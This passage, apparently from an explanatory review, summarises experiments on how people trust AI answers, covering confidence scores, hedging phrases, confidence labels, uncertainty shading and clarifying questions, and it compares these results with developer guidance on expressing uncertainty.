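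Rescaling could help people choose between agents, even though it can't improve the ranking within one system. If the first agent's scores were usually too high and developers corrected them, its 93% might fall below the other agent's 87%. Without such a correction, teams were right 52.3% of the time when they chose an answer because of its confidence, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. However, they cited confidence in only 2.2% of decisions, and may have used it mainly when they had no other basis for choosing.

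Teams did better when they judged an agent by its record. On other questions, the agents could answer without consulting anyone, and a team could silence an agent it didn't trust. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would silence it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, and together the teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every agent would perform. But teams usually silenced an agent too late, after it had lost them points.

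## How uncertainty in words and marks changes trust

Chatbots rarely show a confidence score, so people usually have to judge an answer by its wording. Suppose the assistant in the example adds "I'm not sure" to some answers, and these words lower User A's trust from 75% to 45%, below her cut-off of 70%.

| Answers with "I'm not sure" | Answers A follows | A's right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
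| None | All 100 | 75 |
| All | None | 70 |
| A random half | The other half | 72.5 |
| The 40 hard ones | The 60 routine ones | 85 |

A hedge on every answer works like a general warning. Hedges improve A's resolution only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people can learn about an answer's reliability by reading it. They compared this with the models' internal confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

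In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

| Model | Questions | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
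| PaLM 2 | Academic, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. The readers also trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions. Believing they knew the subject made little difference. With GPT-3.5's explanations, people who expected to do well on a topic had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for everyone else, and both groups had a calibration error of about 0.29.

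In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers in nine styles. The researchers prompted the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to add a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted an answer more when its wording was more confident or its explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. User C may be mistakenly trusting longer explanations more on hard questions.

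Prompting a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons for doubt. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but in the "not sure" version it added that they might be moving in different directions.

The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of internal confidence, so they could see what would happen if the two matched. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. For all three models, readers in this subset were better calibrated and had a higher AUC than readers of the ordinary explanations.

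This was a simulation, and its participants had read hedges unrelated to the model's confidence. People who learned that a model's hedges matched its confidence might respond to them more strongly. But the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give good results, though they report that other cut-offs made little difference.

Although matching the wording to the model's confidence improved resolution, it didn't make participants' own answers more accurate, either. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the people who predicted incomes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. Recognizing a doubtful answer would be more useful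 to someone who could look up the correct one.

### How people react to a hedge

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. They relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 0% of those that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's".

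The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may be chance. The reaction to "not completely sure" is more worrying, because the phrase literally fits an answer that is 95% likely to be right. The assistant could honestly add it to its routine answers, but A might then discard 57 right ones. "Maybe" probably contributed to the effect, but developers can't assume that people will read a mild hedge as mild.

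Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were added to AI answers at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight, and all could use any other source. For some participants, half of the AI's answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half included an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

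First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers than people who saw none. An exploratory analysis suggested that the improvement came from people relying less on the AI's wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear," had similar but weaker effects, none statistically significant. This may be because such phrases can describe the state of medical knowledge rather than the AI's grasp of it, which gives people less reason to look for a better source.

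Random hedges improved accuracy with an AI that got half of its yes-or-no questions right. Such an AI is no better than a coin flip, so people lost little by relying on it less, as Berger and colleagues' formula implies. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same hedges would probably have made people's answers worse. The hedges may also have prompted some participants to search for themselves, which could have improved their choices.

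### Hedges that track errors

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared well-placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In recorded puzzle games, a person who could see a target pattern told an AI, GPT-4.1, which of 24 pieces to place. The AI could see the pieces but not the pattern, and an instruction such as "the pink piece" could fit several of them. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who decided after each of the AI's messages whether to accept its move or do something else, such as ask it to explain. The researchers deliberately chose difficult moves, of which the AI had got 36% right.

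In the table, a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ordinary message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
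| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| The ordinary message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

With the ordinary message, people's ratings were no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The AI often just repeated the instruction, which gave people no basis for judging. This suggests that a newer model's messages can be just as uninformative as those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, though the task is too different for this to count as a replication.

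Describing the piece helped a lot, even though the description expressed no doubt. It let people compare what the AI had placed with what they had asked for, and they rejected more wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further. People who saw these hedges made about as many good decisions as people who could see the board.

The researchers could place these hedges well only because they knew which moves were wrong. A real assistant would have to rely on its own uncertainty, and GPT-4.1's confidence on these moves had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Of the hedges based on its uncertainty, 69% fell on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong. Hedges still lowered acceptance of right moves, to 49% from 87% for the same moves without hedges.

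The differences between this group and the people who saw only descriptions could be due to chance. If they are real, they would matter more with a better AI. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates, these hedges would have cut good decisions from 75 per 100 to 59.

Kim and colleagues reported that hedges improved accuracy in their medical experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues cite it as evidence that hedges reduce reliance without improving accuracy. The two groups' experiments are compatible. Badly placed hedges can help when an AI is wrong half the time and people have other sources, even though the hedges don't show which answers are wrong.

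### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Even an answer with no hedges can contain signs that it is unreliable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources.

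Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation here means the supporting detail that chatbots usually add, which argues for the answer and may not reflect how the model reached it. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can therefore do harm, as it did when Bansal and colleagues gave people explanations for law school questions.

When answers included links to sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. People can use a link to check an answer, whereas an explanation on its own often gives them only more text to believe. The benefit depends on whether the links work and support the answer, and whether people are willing to open them. Participants who saw sources or explanations were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up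 question.

People were less likely to rely on a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain one, and those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Users would also lose this warning sign if newer models wrote more consistent explanations for their wrong answers.

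### Confidence labels

Some designers have tried putting labels next to a chatbot's answer instead of hedges inside it. Warren, Eser and colleagues tested several in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a high or low confidence label, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator at all. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right or wrong.

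Among people who saw some sign of confidence, average ratings of the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale were as follows.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |

Random confidence indicators changed people's ratings as much as whether the answer was true. Their effect was about the same on right and wrong answers, so high confidence made a wrong dose more believable and low confidence made a right one less believable. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show how often people would accept right answers or reject wrong ones. But the ratings suggest that the indicators changed the level of trust and not its resolution, as one would expect from random labels.

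The effect was small, at 0.15 of a point, and even answers with low confidence scored above the middle of the scale. In the trivia task, by contrast, participants almost always rejected answers with "I'm not sure". Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment had no decision to make and nothing at stake, so they may have given the indicators little attention.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Because each person saw only one answer, the experiment can't show whether people would learn over time to use good labels or ignore bad ones.

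People also disagree about what a label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

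That last reading could lead people to skip worthwhile checks because they think the system has already done them. In the earlier example of high-stakes work, checking an answer that is 85% likely to be right takes 4 minutes and is worth 0.8 × 0.15 × 300 = 36 minutes.

### Marks on doubtful words and claims

An uncertainty label for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared such labels with more detailed marks. The study gave 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a percentage for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with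 darker shading where the model had given the word a lower probability. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

| Marks | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 45% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 43% | 65% |

None of the marks significantly changed accuracy or made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words in red raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although one might expect it to lower agreement. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as approved, as Cabrera's participants may have done with reviews that had no note.

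Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would fit equally well, and it may give a high probability to a false date. Kim and colleagues point out in their medical study that the probability of generating some text may not be what users mean by uncertainty.

People checked less when they saw the diagram of arguments. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. Accuracy stayed about the same, but these people had partly replaced outside sources with the model's estimates of its own reliability, which would be a mistake wherever those estimates are poor.

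Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to test the estimates that language models typically produce, which are often overconfident. Their results therefore don't rule out a benefit from better marks. Highlighting uncertain parts of an answer raised trust in their experiment but lowered it in Bo and colleagues' experiment, where it had the same drawback as the disclaimer, because people followed less of the right advice as well as less of the wrong advice.

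Warren and colleagues describe a more encouraging study, in which highlighting parts of an answer by how factual they were made the answer easier to check and increased people's trust. Easier checking is useful in itself, but whether the extra trust was deserved depends on how accurate the answers and the highlighting were.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask. This should improve its answers, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that asking can also make people less careful with those answers. They asked 180 people to make three everyday choices each, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. One of its three recommendations met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

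People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including those with mistakes. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown this change in behavior.

Participants were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the plan that one of the assistant's questions had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether a user wants to install the lock herself, follow her preference, and still miss the deadline. Her answer is good evidence that the assistant knows her preference but very little evidence that it has met her other requirements.

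These mistakes were hard to spot in any case. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

### Do models' words match their confidence?

The gap between the models' AUC of about 0.75 and their readers' 0.59 suggests that ordinary explanations leave out most of the information in the models' internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations, which can be too convincing. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

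Later models have the same problem in the puzzle game. Poelitz and colleagues replayed its instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and separately asked each model to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. As instructions became vaguer, these estimates became less certain, but the models' replies hedged in less than 1% of cases. GPT-5 replied with a clarifying question to 16.7% of instructions, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-4.1 to 3.5%.

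The models also made many mistakes without being uncertain. When look-alikes replaced clearly different pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. They often put almost as much confidence in one wrong piece as they would have put in the right one, rather than dividing it among several similar pieces. More honest wording can't help with errors like these, because the models have no uncertainty to report.

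Where a model's confidence is informative, developers can try to put it into words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to do this without retraining the model:

1. Estimate the model's confidence in an answer. In the version that worked best, the researchers asked each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 18 of the 20 agreed, the confidence was 90%.
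2. Correct the estimate, using questions with known answers.
3. Look up hedging phrases that readers would take to mean about that level of confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases.

The correction in step 2 has the same form as Li and Steyvers' model of how people learn to read an AI's confidence, except that the developer does the learning. For instance, an intercept (b) of 0 and a slope (w) of 0.5 lower a confidence of 90% to 75% and one of 99% to 91%.

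For step 3, the researchers collected hedging phrases and had language models rate how confident statements containing them sounded. They recorded both the average and the spread of these ratings, because a phrase that one reader takes to mean 50% and another 90% is a poor way to express 70%. The system looks for phrases that match on both average and spread.

The method reduced calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions when the researchers fitted the correction on part of the same set, and by 30% to 62% when they fitted it on a different set. The method also did better than prompting models to hedge.

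However, three small language models, not people, rated the rewritten answers. Yeh and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones, but that doesn't show how people would act on the answers. Asking every question 20 times also takes a lot of computation. And the correction can't improve the ranking of answers, for the same reason that rescaling a score can't. At best, readers of the new wording would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's confidence does. For the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, that would still be a large improvement.

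### What developers ask for

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges and cites the medical experiment. Its examples range from "I am 60% confident that…" to "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Microsoft presents these hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. This is good advice if the tests also count how often users reject correct answers.

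OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging on everything would improve the assistant's 25 wrong answers and worsen its 75 right ones. A model can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so the best it can do is hedge where an error is likely.

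The ranking also places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer. This makes sense if people sometimes act on answers despite the hedge. In the puzzle experiment, participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that came with a hedge. A 2025 version of the Model Spec added a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. This links hedging to the stakes as well as to the chance of error, much as the rule for checking does.

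The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and it treats needless caveats as a fault. It also says people's trust in a source should depend on how reliable that source is. Together, these amount to asking Claude to hedge in proportion to its doubt.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee that models behave this way. In the puzzle game, GPT-5.5 almost never hedged, even though it placed the wrong piece about a third of the time and those errors would surely affect what a user did next.
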